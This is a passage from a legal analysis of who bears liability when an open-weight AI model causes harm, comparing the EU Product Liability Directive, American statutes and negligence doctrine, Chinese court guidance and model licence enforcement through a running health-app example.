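If a state misses the deadline, an injured person generally cannot enforce the directive against a private company. National courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, and the state may owe compensation for the delay. In the meantime, a user in Vienna could have a weaker claim than a user in Budapest with the same injury from the same app.

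Whether the new rules apply depends on when the product reached the market, not when it hurt someone. The original text covered products placed on the market "after 9 December 2026", but a correction in May 2026 changed this to "after 8 December". Older products stay under the 1985 rules, although Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* points out that a substantial modification can bring one under the new rules. If a company replaced the model inside an existing health app in January 2027, the new rules might therefore apply to the app.

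### The running example under the directive

Suppose the company launches its health app in Germany after 9 December, and a user follows its advice, is injured and loses 1,000,000 euros. The company developed the app and put its name on it, so it is the manufacturer. Under recital 15, it is liable for the free model inside the app as well as for its own work. This holds even if weights are not software, because the directive defines a component as any item, "tangible or intangible", that is part of a product.

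The user has to prove that they were injured, that the finished app was defective, and that the defect caused the injury. They do not have to find out which step in the derivation chain introduced the fault, which removes most of the difficulty of tracing the model's ancestry.

The directive also makes this easier to prove. Once the claim looks plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, which could include test reports and training data, as Freshfields lawyers explain in Chambers' *Product Liability & Safety 2026* (2026). If the company refuses, the court must presume that the app was defective. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the user needs to show only that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely, and the court must then presume it. Recital 48 gives machine learning as an example of such complexity. The company can try to rebut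 each presumption.

The company's best argument may be that the app only gave the user information. Recital 13 excludes information from the definition of a product, along with the contents of e-books and media files. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice similarly held, under the old directive, that wrong advice did not make an Austrian newspaper a defective product. The newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours when it should have said minutes, and a reader who followed the advice had a toxic reaction.

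A court could extend this reasoning to a chatbot, but the new directive gives it good reasons not to. The directive counts AI systems as products, and a manufacturer that designs a product capable of unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. A health app also generates its own advice, whereas a newspaper prints a columnist's, so bad advice from the app is a failure of the product the company sold. If courts extended the reasoning anyway, the directive would do little for people injured by what a model told them.

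The company's other defences are weaker:

| Defence | Why it would probably fail |
|---|---|
| "Our terms of use exclude liability" | A contract cannot limit liability to the injured person |
| "The hobbyists removed the refusals" | An act by a third party does not reduce the manufacturer's liability |
| "We didn't know the model was faulty" | Strict liability does not depend on what the company knew |
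| "Nobody could have discovered the fault" | The company would have to prove this, and ordinary testing might have revealed the fault |

The last of these, the development risk defence, varies by country. Germany keeps it, but Finland does not plan to offer it. It helps the company most if the fault was so rare that no reasonable set of test questions would have triggered it.

If the claim succeeds, the company owes the whole 1,000,000 euros, since the directive allows no cap. The directive lets it recover money from others, a right called recourse, only if they are also liable under the directive. The collective, the hobbyists and the merge author are not liable if they acted non-commercially, so the company would bear the whole loss.

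### Changing one fact at a time

The volunteers' position depends on staying out of business, so small changes in how they work can matter a great deal.

If the collective accepts voluntary donations, it should remain exempt. The directive does not mention donations, but it treats non-profits as normally non-commercial, and a court could look to the Cyber Resilience Act for guidance. A compulsory "donation" before each download would in effect be a price. Donated computing time should put the exemption at no greater risk than donated money.

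The collective would face a greater risk of liability if it kept its weights free but charged businesses to run the model on its own servers. The directive covers software however people access it, including through the cloud, so the paid hosted version would be a commercial product. If the health company had rented that version and the model was defective, the user could claim the full 1,000,000 euros from either the company or the collective.

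In the running example, however, the company used a merged descendant of the free download. A court might treat the download as a separate, non-commercial gift, or as an advertisement for the paid service. If the court saw it as an advertisement, the collective could be liable too, unless it proved that the fault probably did not exist when it released the model. That defence would depend on whether the base model already gave as many wrong doses as the finished app.

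Collecting personal data can also end the exemption. A collective that demands an email address before each download, and uses the addresses to promote its other projects, has supplied the model in exchange for data. The position is less clear if it uses the addresses only to warn people about dangerous faults. The directive excuses data used "exclusively" for security, compatibility or interoperability, but a warning about wrong doses concerns safety, and not obviously security. A cautious collective might therefore collect nothing and lose its only means of reaching the people who need the warning. An address list would have helped LAION, which could only urge the holders of old copies to clean them.

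The merge author could lose the exemption by selling the merged model, even as a hobbyist charging subscribers a few euros a month. The author would then be the manufacturer of a component, and jointly liable with the company if the merged model was defective. If the company could pay only 200,000 euros, the user could collect the other 800,000 from the merge author, provided someone could identify the author and the author had the money.

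Finally, if the company is insolvent and the volunteers have earned nothing, the user may receive little or no compensation under the directive. A distributor can be liable if nobody can identify a responsible business in the EU, but that does not help here because the app's maker is known. Member states can choose to set up compensation schemes for such cases, preferably without public money. If the app is a medical device, a separate EU law requires its manufacturer to have enough financial cover for potential claims. For other apps, the directive does not require any insurance.

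### Claims based on fault

The exemption for volunteers applies only to claims under the directive. National laws that make people pay for careless harm still apply, generally whether or not the careless person was in business. In Germany, for example, fault-based liability under section 823(1) of the Civil Code exists alongside strict product liability, as IBF Solutions notes. A user who cannot get compensation from an insolvent company could try to sue the collective, a hobbyist or the merge author under such laws.

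The licence would offer little protection against a claim from the user, who never agreed to it. Its disclaimer may be more useful against a claim from the company, which accepted the licence when it downloaded the model. Many German lawyers also treat open-source software as a gift, and under German law, a donor is liable to the recipient only for intent or gross negligence.

The user would mainly struggle to prove the claim, because the directive's presumptions don't apply. They would have to show that a particular volunteer was careless and that the carelessness caused the injury. A hobbyist who deliberately removed the refusals would find it harder to deny carelessness than the collective would. The merge author published a model without testing it, but could argue that someone who uploads an experimental file owes no duty of care to the patients of a health company they don't know. The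 user would also need detailed evidence about each version, which a claim against the company wouldn't require.

In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made fault easier to prove, partly by letting courts presume in some cases that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output. It withdrew the proposal in 2025. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a European Parliament debate in October 2026 in which Socialist and Green members called for a new liability law. The centre-right's Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act already provides a full set of rules. In an interview with Jahangir (2026), *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, the Socialist member Brando Benifei also discussed how hard it is to assign responsibility along the chain of AI developers.

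Supporters of a new law have AI companies in mind. But a law that made fault easier to prove would also make it easier to sue volunteers, unless it had an exemption like the one in the Product Liability Directive.

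## How do American and Chinese law treat people who release models?

American law has no general equivalent of the EU's exemption for non-commercial software, and China's highest court offered a partial one only in September 2026. The new American statutes on AI models cover only very large ones. In the United States, an injured person's claim against a volunteer therefore depends mainly on older rules about carelessness and defective products. These rules vary by state, and judges developed them for machines, books and medicines.

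### Which models the American statutes cover

In SB 1047, a bill passed in August 2024, California's legislature tried to divide responsibility between a model's original developer and the people who modify it. The bill covered models whose training took more than $10^{26}$ FLOP and cost more than $100 million. Someone who fine-tuned such a model became the developer of a new covered model only if the fine-tuning used at least $3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP and cost more than $10 million. If the changes were smaller, the original developer still had to take reasonable care that the modified versions did not pose an unreasonable risk of extreme harm, such as mass casualties.

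SB 1047 would have set the fine-tuner's threshold at 30% of the threshold for a new model, close to the one-third in the European Commission's guidelines. The original developer would have remained responsible for smaller changes, whereas under the EU's rules perhaps nobody is responsible for them.

Critics, including the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, argued that the bill would discourage open release, because developers cannot control what strangers do with published weights. The bill's defenders could reply that it required reasonable care rather than a guarantee, and that developers needed to be able to shut down only the copies they still controlled. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, arguing instead that a law focused on the most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous.

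A year later Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It keeps the threshold of $10^{26}$ FLOP but drops the duty of care for other people's modifications. Developers above the threshold must publish a report on each new model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and only they can be fined.

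A hobbyist who lightly fine-tunes a huge open-weight model is probably not a "frontier developer" under SB 53, because the law defines that as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power themselves to reach the threshold for a "frontier model". The fine-tuned model could still count as a new frontier model, because the computing power used for the original training and any later fine-tuning both count towards the threshold.

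The definition also covers a person who "initiated the training" of a model, which might help identify the people who launch a decentralised run that nobody controls afterwards. They could still argue that they had not used the computing power themselves and that it belonged to the contributors.

New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 also covered some models made by distillation. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that made it similar to California's law.

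| Law | Threshold for the original model | When a modifier becomes responsible | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | More than $10^{26}$ FLOP and $100 million | At $3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, costing more than $10 million | Vetoed in 2024 |
| SB 53 | More than $10^{26}$ FLOP | Probably after using more than $10^{26}$ FLOP themselves | In force |
| RAISE Act, as amended | More than $10^{26}$ FLOP | Probably the same as in SB 53 | Due to take effect in January 2027 |

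Volunteer projects are far below these thresholds. The collective in the running example used $7.2 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, about 140 times too little. Covenant-72B was about 210 times below the line and BLOOM about 260 times. The trillion-parameter model that BlockEden.xyz reported on could eventually cross it. If the model used all its parameters on every token, it would reach $10^{26}$ FLOP after

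$$\frac{10^{26}}{6 \times 10^{12}} \approx 1.7 \times 10^{13} \text{ tokens}$$

or about 17 trillion tokens, slightly more than the collective used for its much smaller model.

Even when a model is above the threshold, these laws would do little for an injured user. State officials enforce them, and California's law concerns catastrophes that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over a billion dollars of damage. Someone who took the wrong dose of a medicine has to sue under ordinary state law.

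### When weights count as a defective product

Most American states, like the EU, impose strict liability on businesses that sell defective products. The user in the running example would first have to show that the health app is a product, because courts have long refused to treat information as one.

In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became critically ill after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms to decide which ones to eat. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book are not a product, and that the publisher had no duty to check them. But the court said software might count as a product if it fails to do what it was designed to do.

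Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs a chatbot app, in Florida after her 14-year-old son killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. The judge also let Garcia proceed against Google on the theory that Google had supplied the underlying model as a component and had taken a substantial part in building it into the app. The parties settled, so no court decided whether Garcia could prove these claims.

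A claim against a model's maker is worth more if the company behind the app cannot pay. Character.AI has since filed for bankruptcy, according to *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* (Kahn, 2026).

The collective in the running example is in a better position than Google was. It had no part in designing the health app, and strict product liability normally applies only to people in the business of selling or distributing products, which usually excludes a volunteer who gives weights away. A company that publishes free weights to attract customers has a much weaker claim to be exempt.

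### What a negligence claim requires

Volunteers have no general exemption from negligence, the American form of fault-based liability. A claimant who has suffered an injury has to establish four things:

1. The defendant owed the claimant a duty to take care.
2. The defendant failed to take reasonable care.
3. The injury would not have happened without that failure.
4. The injury was the kind of harm that made the conduct careless, and was not too remote from it.

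Courts often judge reasonable care by comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it would probably prevent. In a 1947 case about a runaway barge, Judge Learned Hand wrote the comparison as

$$B < P \times L$$

where $B$ is the burden of the precaution, $P$ the probability of the accident and $L$ the loss. If the inequality holds, leaving out the precaution is careless. Suppose that testing the merged model would have cost 2,000 euros and reduced the chance of the user's 1,000,000-euro loss by one percentage point. The test would have saved 10,000 euros on average, so the company should have run it.

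The formula is less damaging to the collective, because the user has to name a precaution that would have prevented this injury and show that the collective could reasonably have been expected to take it. Filtering dangerous biology out of the training data may be cheap, but it wouldn't have prevented a wrong dose.

### When somebody else removes the safeguard

The collective would also blame the hobbyists for removing the refusals. New York's highest court considered a similar defence in *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980). A factory had cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastic-moulding machine to make strings of beads, and a 17-year-old worker injured his hand by reaching through the hole. Although there was evidence that the manufacturer knew what its customer had done, the court ruled for the manufacturer because the machine was safe when sold and the customer had deliberately bypassed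 the safety feature.

If a court applied that reasoning to weights, the collective would have a strong defence. But a machine's guard works until someone physically alters it, whereas fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards even when its purpose is harmless. A court might decide that safeguards this fragile were defective from the start.

In the New York case *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), a 17-year-old had lost his hand and part of his forearm in a meat grinder whose guard someone had removed. The court held that a manufacturer protected by the *Robinson* rule may still have a duty to warn people of the danger of using the machine without its guard. The collective should therefore say prominently that fine-tuning can remove its model's refusals. The health company downloaded a merged descendant and may never have seen the collective's page, so the collective could argue that a warning would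 have made no difference.

Many other states hold manufacturers responsible for modifications they could reasonably foresee. People remove refusals on purpose so often that the collective would find it hard to deny foreseeing this modification. To hold the collective liable, the user still has to prove that releasing the model was careless.

American law is less favorable to the hobbyists' argument that the merged model would have lacked its refusals anyway. If removing the refusals took both hobbyists' changes, each change was necessary for the harm. If either change would have been enough, courts can use a rule they developed for fires. When two people carelessly start fires that join and burn down a house, most courts hold both responsible, even if either fire alone would have destroyed it.

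Another rule helps claimants when only one of two careless people caused the injury and nobody can tell which. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters in California fired in the claimant's direction and a pellet hit his eye. The court required each hunter to prove that the pellet was not his. If both hobbyists had trained on unchecked medical text and a wrong dose came from one of them, the user could try the same argument. But courts usually expect the claimant to sue everyone who might have caused the injury, which is impossible if one of them used an untraceable account.

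### Who can be sued when a group has no legal form?

Under American partnership law, two or more people who carry on a business for profit as co-owners form a general partnership, even if they never meant to. Each partner can be personally liable for all of the partnership's debts. Three disputes about cryptocurrency projects run by decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs) show how far this can reach. Members of a DAO govern a project by voting with digital tokens.

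A thief stole about $55 million from users of bZx, a lending service, after tricking one of its developers with a phishing email. In 2023 a federal judge in California let the victims pursue a negligence claim against people who held bZx's tokens, because the victims had plausibly alleged that the holders were partners. The holders' power to vote on how to run the project and spend its money supported that allegation.

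The project later took the name Ooki DAO. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), a federal regulator, alleged that the founders had transferred the business to the DAO partly to escape regulation. A judge ruled that the CFTC could sue the DAO as an unincorporated association and could deliver the legal papers through the website's help chat. When nobody formally defended the case, the court imposed a penalty of $643,542 and ordered the website to close.

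In 2024 another California judge allowed an investor to sue Lido DAO, a cryptocurrency service, as a general partnership. He kept three investment firms in the case because the investor had alleged that they took an active part in running Lido. He dismissed a fourth firm because the investor had not alleged enough about its role.

These rulings are weaker than they may look. In the bZx and Lido cases, the judges assumed the claimants' allegations were true and decided only that the cases could continue. Ooki DAO lost by default. Still, the courts did not accept that leaving a project unregistered put it beyond the law.

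A volunteer collective does not aim to make a profit, so a court would more probably treat a group like BigScience as a non-profit association. California law protects the members of such an association from its debts if their only connection to it is membership. In some other states, members who authorised or approved the harmful act can be liable. Everyone remains responsible for their own carelessness, so the person who decided to release an untested model faces more legal risk than somebody who translated a few prompts.

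The participants in Covenant-72B received cryptocurrency, but selling computing time doesn't make someone a co-owner of the business. People who had voting rights over the network and shared in its profits would be easier to describe as partners. If Sam Dare's account of Jacob Steeves's influence over Bittensor is right, a court could disregard the claim that nobody controls the network.

In the Ooki case, the CFTC defined the association's members as the token holders who voted. Summer Mersinger, one of the agency's own commissioners, objected that this discouraged people from taking part in governance and could make a holder liable after voting on something unrelated to the offence. A collective could have the same problem if members who voted on an ethical charter faced more liability than those who didn't vote.

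### What the Volunteer Protection Act covers

The federal Volunteer Protection Act of 1997 protects volunteers of a non-profit organisation from claims for ordinary negligence, on these conditions:

- the volunteer was acting within the scope of their responsibilities;
- they received no pay beyond reasonable expenses, and no more than $500 a year in anything else of value;
- they held any licence that the activity required;
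- they did not cause the harm through wilful, criminal or reckless misconduct, gross negligence, or conscious and flagrant indifference to the rights or safety of the person harmed.

The act also excludes harm caused while driving vehicles such as cars and boats, and a state can opt out of it for cases in which everyone involved is from that state.

A volunteer who tests models for EleutherAI's non-profit institute could probably rely on this protection. The institute itself could not, so an injured person could still sue the institute, which can buy insurance, instead of the volunteer.

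It is less clear whether the act protects members of an informal collective. Its definition covers organisations run for public benefit, mainly for purposes such as education or health, and does not expressly require them to incorporate. But a member would have to show that an organisation existed and had given them particular responsibilities, and written roles like BigCode's would help show this. If a company ran the project, as one partly ran BigScience, the organisation its members worked for might not be a non-profit.

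The act does not protect the two hobbyists or the merge author, because they worked alone. A pool participant who earned more than $500 a year in cryptocurrency would not count as a volunteer. A hobbyist who deliberately removed safeguards might be too reckless to qualify for protection, even as a member of a non-profit.

### The push for stricter liability in Congress

In September 2026, Senate negotiators began discussing a federal "duty of care" that would require companies to design their AI products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government would also be able to block the release of some models, with a role for federal courts, according to *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026). The draft would override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), so it could displace SB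 53 and the RAISE Act.

The bill would let the commerce secretary demand proof that a developer had taken reasonable precautions, and send government examiners to test its products. But President Trump suggested he would not sign new rules for AI, saying the government already had enough power over technology companies. A Chinese news site relaying a Reuters report therefore gave the bill little chance of becoming law (*美参议院酝酿AI监管立法*, 凤凰网, 2026).

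A duty of care still depends on fault, since a developer who took reasonable precautions has met it. Other legislators want developers to face more lawsuits. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, introduced a bill to make the developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking, as Graham (2026) reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*. Supporters argue that the bill would give companies more reason to prevent attacks by rogue agents, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. A House Democrat circulated a draft bill to make it easier for injured people to sue AI developers, as Law360 reported in *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

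By October, strict liability for AI developers was also gaining support. Kahn warns that it might not work and could curtail open-source development.

The objection is strongest for people who give their work away, as in the European debate over free software. A company that runs its own model can raise its prices to cover claims, buy insurance and withdraw a version that causes harm, but a collective could do little except stop publishing.

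How much a new law would affect volunteers depends partly on which models it covers. Law360 says the senators are targeting the makers and users of "advanced" models. If "advanced" were defined by a threshold like SB 53's, the collective's model would be far below it. Volunteers could still suffer indirectly, because companies might stop releasing the large models that many hobbyists fine-tune.

The second is who counts as a developer. The AI LEAD Act, which Hawley and the Democrat Dick Durbin introduced in September 2025, would treat deployers as developers if they substantially modified or deliberately misused a system. A test based on modification could cover people like the hobbyists, who fall below every computing threshold. It could also cover someone who made a model safer, unless the law tied liability to the danger the change created.

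### China's guidance for judges

China has no dedicated AI law. On 7 September 2026 its Supreme People's Court issued a 24-article opinion on how judges should apply existing law to AI disputes (*最高法发布《关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见》*, 最高人民法院, 2026). The claimant must show that the defendant was at fault, unless another law provides for strict liability or presumes fault. Judges should consider how people use the AI, how autonomous and transparent it is, what risks it poses, and what its developers and providers did, or could have done, to prevent harm. They should also consider that the makers of open and closed models differ in how much they can control.

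The opinion has a separate article on open-source software. When judges decide whether an original or later developer is liable, they must weigh four factors, among others:

- the type of open-source licence;
- the specific restrictions it places on users' rights;
- the developer's safety and compliance measures;
- how much the developer disclosed.

They should then give open-source developers an "appropriate" exemption. The article goes further for people who provide some of the code modules needed to develop AI software, if the modules are free and open-source. If these people have publicly explained what the modules do and what safety risks they carry, a court may, but does not have to, decide that they are not liable for harm from somebody else's use.

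In a commentary quoted in *最高法明确涉AI知产纠纷案件审理规则，专家详解* (安, 2026), the court's drafters said that people who release software for free should owe a lower duty of care than commercial suppliers, because they earn nothing from licensing it and usually cannot control what others do with it. The court was less lenient towards businesses. While reviewing the draft, members of its judicial committee wanted to restrain developers' and providers' pursuit of profit and make them take more responsibility for safety, according to *技术不是“免责牌”，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任* (人民法院报, 2026).

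Zhao Jingwu, a law professor at Beihang University, interprets the factors as a way to decide whether a developer took reasonable care. In *开源创新能有多大容错空间？* (孙, 2026), he predicts that the article will reassure publishers, contributors and the managers of open-source communities.

### Have Chinese developers disclosed enough?

The lawyer You Yunting doubts that China's best-known open models meet the condition. In an article republished as *最高院出台新规* (虎嗅网, 2026), he examined the licences of DeepSeek-R1, GLM-5.3, Kimi-K3 and Qwen3.8-27B. All four disclaim liability, but none explains what the model is for or what risks it carries. He argues that disclaiming liability does not count as disclosing risks, and that a developer should actively tell people that a model may invent facts, produce infringing content or help someone make a deepfake.

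He recommends a licence that also covers the model's intended uses, its known limits, forbidden uses, a way to report faults, and advice for deployers. He blames the gaps in current licences partly on industry habit and partly on competition, because a short, familiar licence gives a customer's lawyers less to object to.

The article requires developers to explain the risks publicly but doesn't specify where, so a good model card might be enough, even if the licence doesn't mention the risks. That would suit volunteer collectives, which often write model cards but rarely draft their own licences. It would also give hobbyists a legal reason to fill in the model card, which many people leave blank.

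It is also unclear whether a model's weights are "code modules". The phrase fits a programming tool such as PyTorch better than a finished model's file of numbers. But You applies the article to complete models, and 安 lists base models among what developers share as open source. The drafters' reasons also apply to weights, since a collective that gives away a model has no more control over its use than one that gives away code. If a court excluded weights from the special rule for modules, the collective could still rely on the general factors or argue that it was not at fault.

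It is also unclear whether the exemption covers injuries to people. The Chinese term in the article, *qinquan*, can mean either infringing a copyright or injuring a person, but the article is in the opinion's section on intellectual property. A judge could therefore limit the exemption to disputes about copyright and similar rights, and decide the health app user's claim under the ordinary fault rule.

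### The running example in China

The user would again start with the company. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* reports that, in an earlier case, a Chinese court held that a generative AI application was a service, so its provider was liable only if at fault. If a court treated the health app the same way, the user would have to prove the company was careless, which the EU's directive does not require. The opinion also contains rules on defective AI products, so the user could argue that the app was a product.

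The user would get some help with evidence. According to *小螺号｜最高法为AI划红线，划出创新的确定性* (程, 2026), if a party holds records and refuses to produce them without good reason, the court can accept the other side's account of what they would show. The company would risk this if it withheld its test results.

| Party | Main issue in the United States | Main issue in China |
|---|---|---|
| Company | Whether the app is a defective product, or the company was careless | Whether the app is a service or a product, and whether the company was at fault |
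| Collective | Whether release was careless, and whether the hobbyists' changes excuse it | Whether it explained the model's functions and risks |
| Hobbyists | Whether removing the refusals was careless and helped to cause the injury | Whether they disclosed the removal, and whether a court will excuse them |
| Merge author | Whether anyone can identify them | The same, and whether the model's page disclosed anything |

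Under the Chinese rule, a hobbyist who wrote "refusals removed" on the model's page might, oddly, escape liability for a danger they created on purpose, because they disclosed the main risk. The judge could still count the lack of safety measures against them. The rule at least rewards the hobbyist for telling the health company what it most needed to know. An American lawyer might worry that the same words proved the removal was deliberate.

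## Can licences and hosting platforms pass duties down the chain?

A collective cannot control its weights once people have downloaded them, but it can attach licence conditions to the download, and the hosting platform can refuse to carry versions that breach those conditions. Neither method passes many duties down the chain. The best-known licence of this kind bans harmful uses but requires almost no safety work, and such terms are usually missing by the time a model reaches an application. A platform can block downloads immediately, but the law seldom requires it to, and it cannot remove copies people already have.

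### BigScience's licence, clause by clause

BLOOM came with a Responsible AI Licence (RAIL), which BigScience (2022) presented as a balance between open access and responsible use. The full text, available as ScanCode LicenseDB's *BigScience RAIL License v1.0*, works like this:

| Paragraph | Effect |
|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | Each contributor gives users a free copyright and patent licence |
| 4 | Anyone who shares the model or a derivative must pass on the use restrictions as "an enforceable provision", supply a copy of the licence, mark changed files and keep existing notices |
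| 5 | Users may run, fine-tune and alter the model, but not for the forbidden uses, and must hold their own users to the same rule |
| 6 | BigScience claims no rights in the model's output, and users answer for what they generate |
| 7 | BigScience may restrict misuse remotely, and users should make reasonable efforts to run the latest version |
| 9 and 10 | BigScience gives no warranty and accepts no liability, as far as the law allows |
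| Attachment A | Thirteen forbidden uses |

BLOOM's licence forbids uses that include harassment, impersonation, exploiting minors, spreading false information to harm people, and predicting who will commit a crime. It defines "derivative" to cover fine-tunes, merges and even models trained on BLOOM's output, and "distribution" to include letting people use the model over the internet.

If the collective in the running example had used this licence, the health company would be in breach, because the twelfth forbidden use is giving medical advice. The hobbyists might not be in breach, because Paragraph 5 expressly allows fine-tuning and the licence does not require anyone to keep a model's refusals, test a new version or report a fault. They would only have to mark the files they had changed and pass the terms on. The closest provision to a duty of correction is the request to run the latest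 version, which does little for somebody using a merged descendant.

The ban on medical advice could still matter after an injury. A company that had received the licence could hardly claim it had not been warned, and the collective could cite the ban if the injured user accused it of carelessness.

### Who could enforce it?

The licensor is "the participants of BigScience", a group of more than 1,000 people with no legal form. To sue, a participant would have to own some right in the model. In the United States and Germany, one co-author can generally take action against an infringer without the others. But someone who wrote test questions is not an author of the weights, and an employee's rights may belong to the employer.

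BigScience later adapted the licence for other people's models. The blog post *Open RAIL M Unclear* (2023) points out that this version requires distributors to make the restrictions enforceable but does not specify who should be able to enforce them. A merge author could copy the restrictions into a new licence, ignore every breach and still comply.

There may also be no copyright to enforce. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, argue that American copyright probably doesn't protect a model's weights. Copyright requires a human author, but an automated process sets the weights, and developers control only the data and the method. The weights are also functional, more like a machine's settings than a piece of writing. Developers could reply that choosing the data and method is creative, and no court has settled the question.

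EU law offers another route, a special right for people who invest substantially in a database. Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models’ weights protected databases?* suggests that this right could cover weights and would give open licences "some teeth", because it could extend to fine-tunes that reuse a substantial part of the original. But only makers based in the EU qualify. The EU's Court of Justice also counts only money spent on gathering existing material, not on creating new material, and training looks more like creation. The article argues that training organises information already in the data, but this is a considerable stretch.

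Without copyright or a database right, a licensor has to rely on contract law, and a contract binds only those who agreed to it. RAIL licences are meant to create a chain of contracts in which each person binds the next. If the first hobbyist leaves out the terms, the merge author and the company may never have agreed to anything, which would leave the collective with a claim only against the hobbyist. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) notes that American courts are also wary of terms that people could reach through a link but never clearly accepted.

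As of late 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no model maker that had sued to enforce such terms, despite what they considered perfect test cases. Licences for Stable Diffusion would almost always forbid sexual images of real people made without consent, but many people made them anyway. San Francisco's city attorney, not a developer, sued websites over such images. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites the alleged military use of Meta's models, which Meta's licence prohibited, as a sign that legal terms give little practical security once weights are public. A volunteer collective is unlikely to sue if Meta, with its large legal department, does not.

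Even if the licensor sued the company and won, the injured user would gain little, because a court would normally order the company to stop using the model or to pay the licensor.

### How many models carry restrictions, and how many keep them

*Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) reported that 0.54% of the models on Hugging Face in late September 2022 used an OpenRAIL licence, the family that grew out of BigScience's licence. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) examined 1.7 million models and reported that 12.1% had licences with use restrictions and 61.5% had open-source licences. Those percentages only make sense as shares of the roughly 650,000 models that had any licence, so about 79,000 models, or 4.6% of the total, had use restrictions. This figure is not strictly comparable with the 0.54% because it also includes company licences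 such as Llama's.

Restrictions are more common among popular models. Chae and colleagues found that 21.2% of the 500 most downloaded models in January 2026 referred to an acceptable use policy. Another 19.2% were Alibaba's Qwen models. Alibaba has published a usage policy for Qwen, but neither the model cards nor the licences mention it, so a user could read everything supplied with the model without learning that the policy exists.

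Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) conducted the largest study of what happens next, *From Hugging Face to GitHub*. They collected records of 364,917 datasets and 1.6 million models, then searched GitHub for software that used the more popular models. To exclude programs that only mentioned a model, they analysed the code and kept the 136,375 projects that loaded one. They then compared the licences at each step using compatibility rules that included the special terms of AI licences.

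By this measure, 35.5% of the 362,424 links between a model and an application broke the model's licence terms. In 84.9% of those cases, the model had an AI-specific licence and the application had a permissive one, which lets people do almost anything. Only 0.4% of applications built on models with AI-specific licences kept a licence of that type.

The 35.5% figure depends heavily on the rules used to compare licences. A European Commission compatibility table, which was written for ordinary software and ignores AI-specific terms, flagged only 3.2% of the links. A mismatch may also be innocent, because many programs contain only an instruction to fetch a model from Hugging Face. The programmer then never distributes the weights and can arguably license the code as they like, while the user gets the model and its licence from the original page. Even so, Jewitt and colleagues show that somebody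 who reads only the application's licence will almost never learn about the restrictions.

Restrictions also disappear earlier, between a model and its derivatives. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* compared 320,065 pairs of parent and child models and found that the licence differed in 15% of them. The changes were broadly from restrictive licences to permissive ones. Google's Gemma licence, for example, requires people to pass on its terms, but its most common replacements were Apache 2.0 and MIT, two standard permissive licences. Some of these changes may be legitimate. The drafters' notes on the *BigScience Open RAIL-M License* explain that a derivative can have any licence that includes the original's use restrictions. The label "Apache 2.0" doesn't show whether somebody has added them.

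*Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, a follow-up by the same team as the GitHub study, suggests that developers neglect licence conditions in general, not just ethical restrictions. Permissive licences have conditions too, chiefly that people who share the work keep the licence text and the copyright notice. Of the 4,077 permissively labelled models the study checked, 95.8% lacked the licence text. Even among applications using models with complete notices, only 5.75% preserved them. If developers don't copy a short notice that has no downside for them, they are unlikely to pass on thirteen prohibitions that might put off customers.

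### When merged models have conflicting licences

A merge inherits the terms of all its parents. If the first parent forbids a set of uses $F_1$ and the second forbids $F_2$, the merge author has to forbid everything in either set:

$$F_{\text{merged}} = F_1 \cup F_2$$

A merged model can easily comply with both parents' licences when they only add prohibitions. For example, a merge of one model under BigScience's terms and another under Apache 2.0 can keep BigScience's restrictions and Apache's notices. If one parent's licence bans commercial use, the merge's licence must ban it too, and the health company could not use the merged model.

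The licences of two parent models sometimes conflict, so that no licence for the merged model can satisfy both. Copyleft licences, such as the GNU General Public License, require derivatives to stay under the same terms and forbid extra restrictions, while BigScience's licence requires derivatives to keep its restrictions. The only safe choice for someone who wants to merge models under these two licences is to replace one of the parents. Publishing the merge anyway would carry a real legal risk only if copyright protects the weights or the merge author had accepted both licences as contracts.

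In the running example, both hobbyists started from the same base model, so the collective's restrictions should apply to the merge through both fine-tunes. A hobbyist who mislabels a fine-tune as Apache 2.0 cannot give away rights that the collective kept. But the merge author would see only the labels, and might believe in good faith that the model carried no restrictions.

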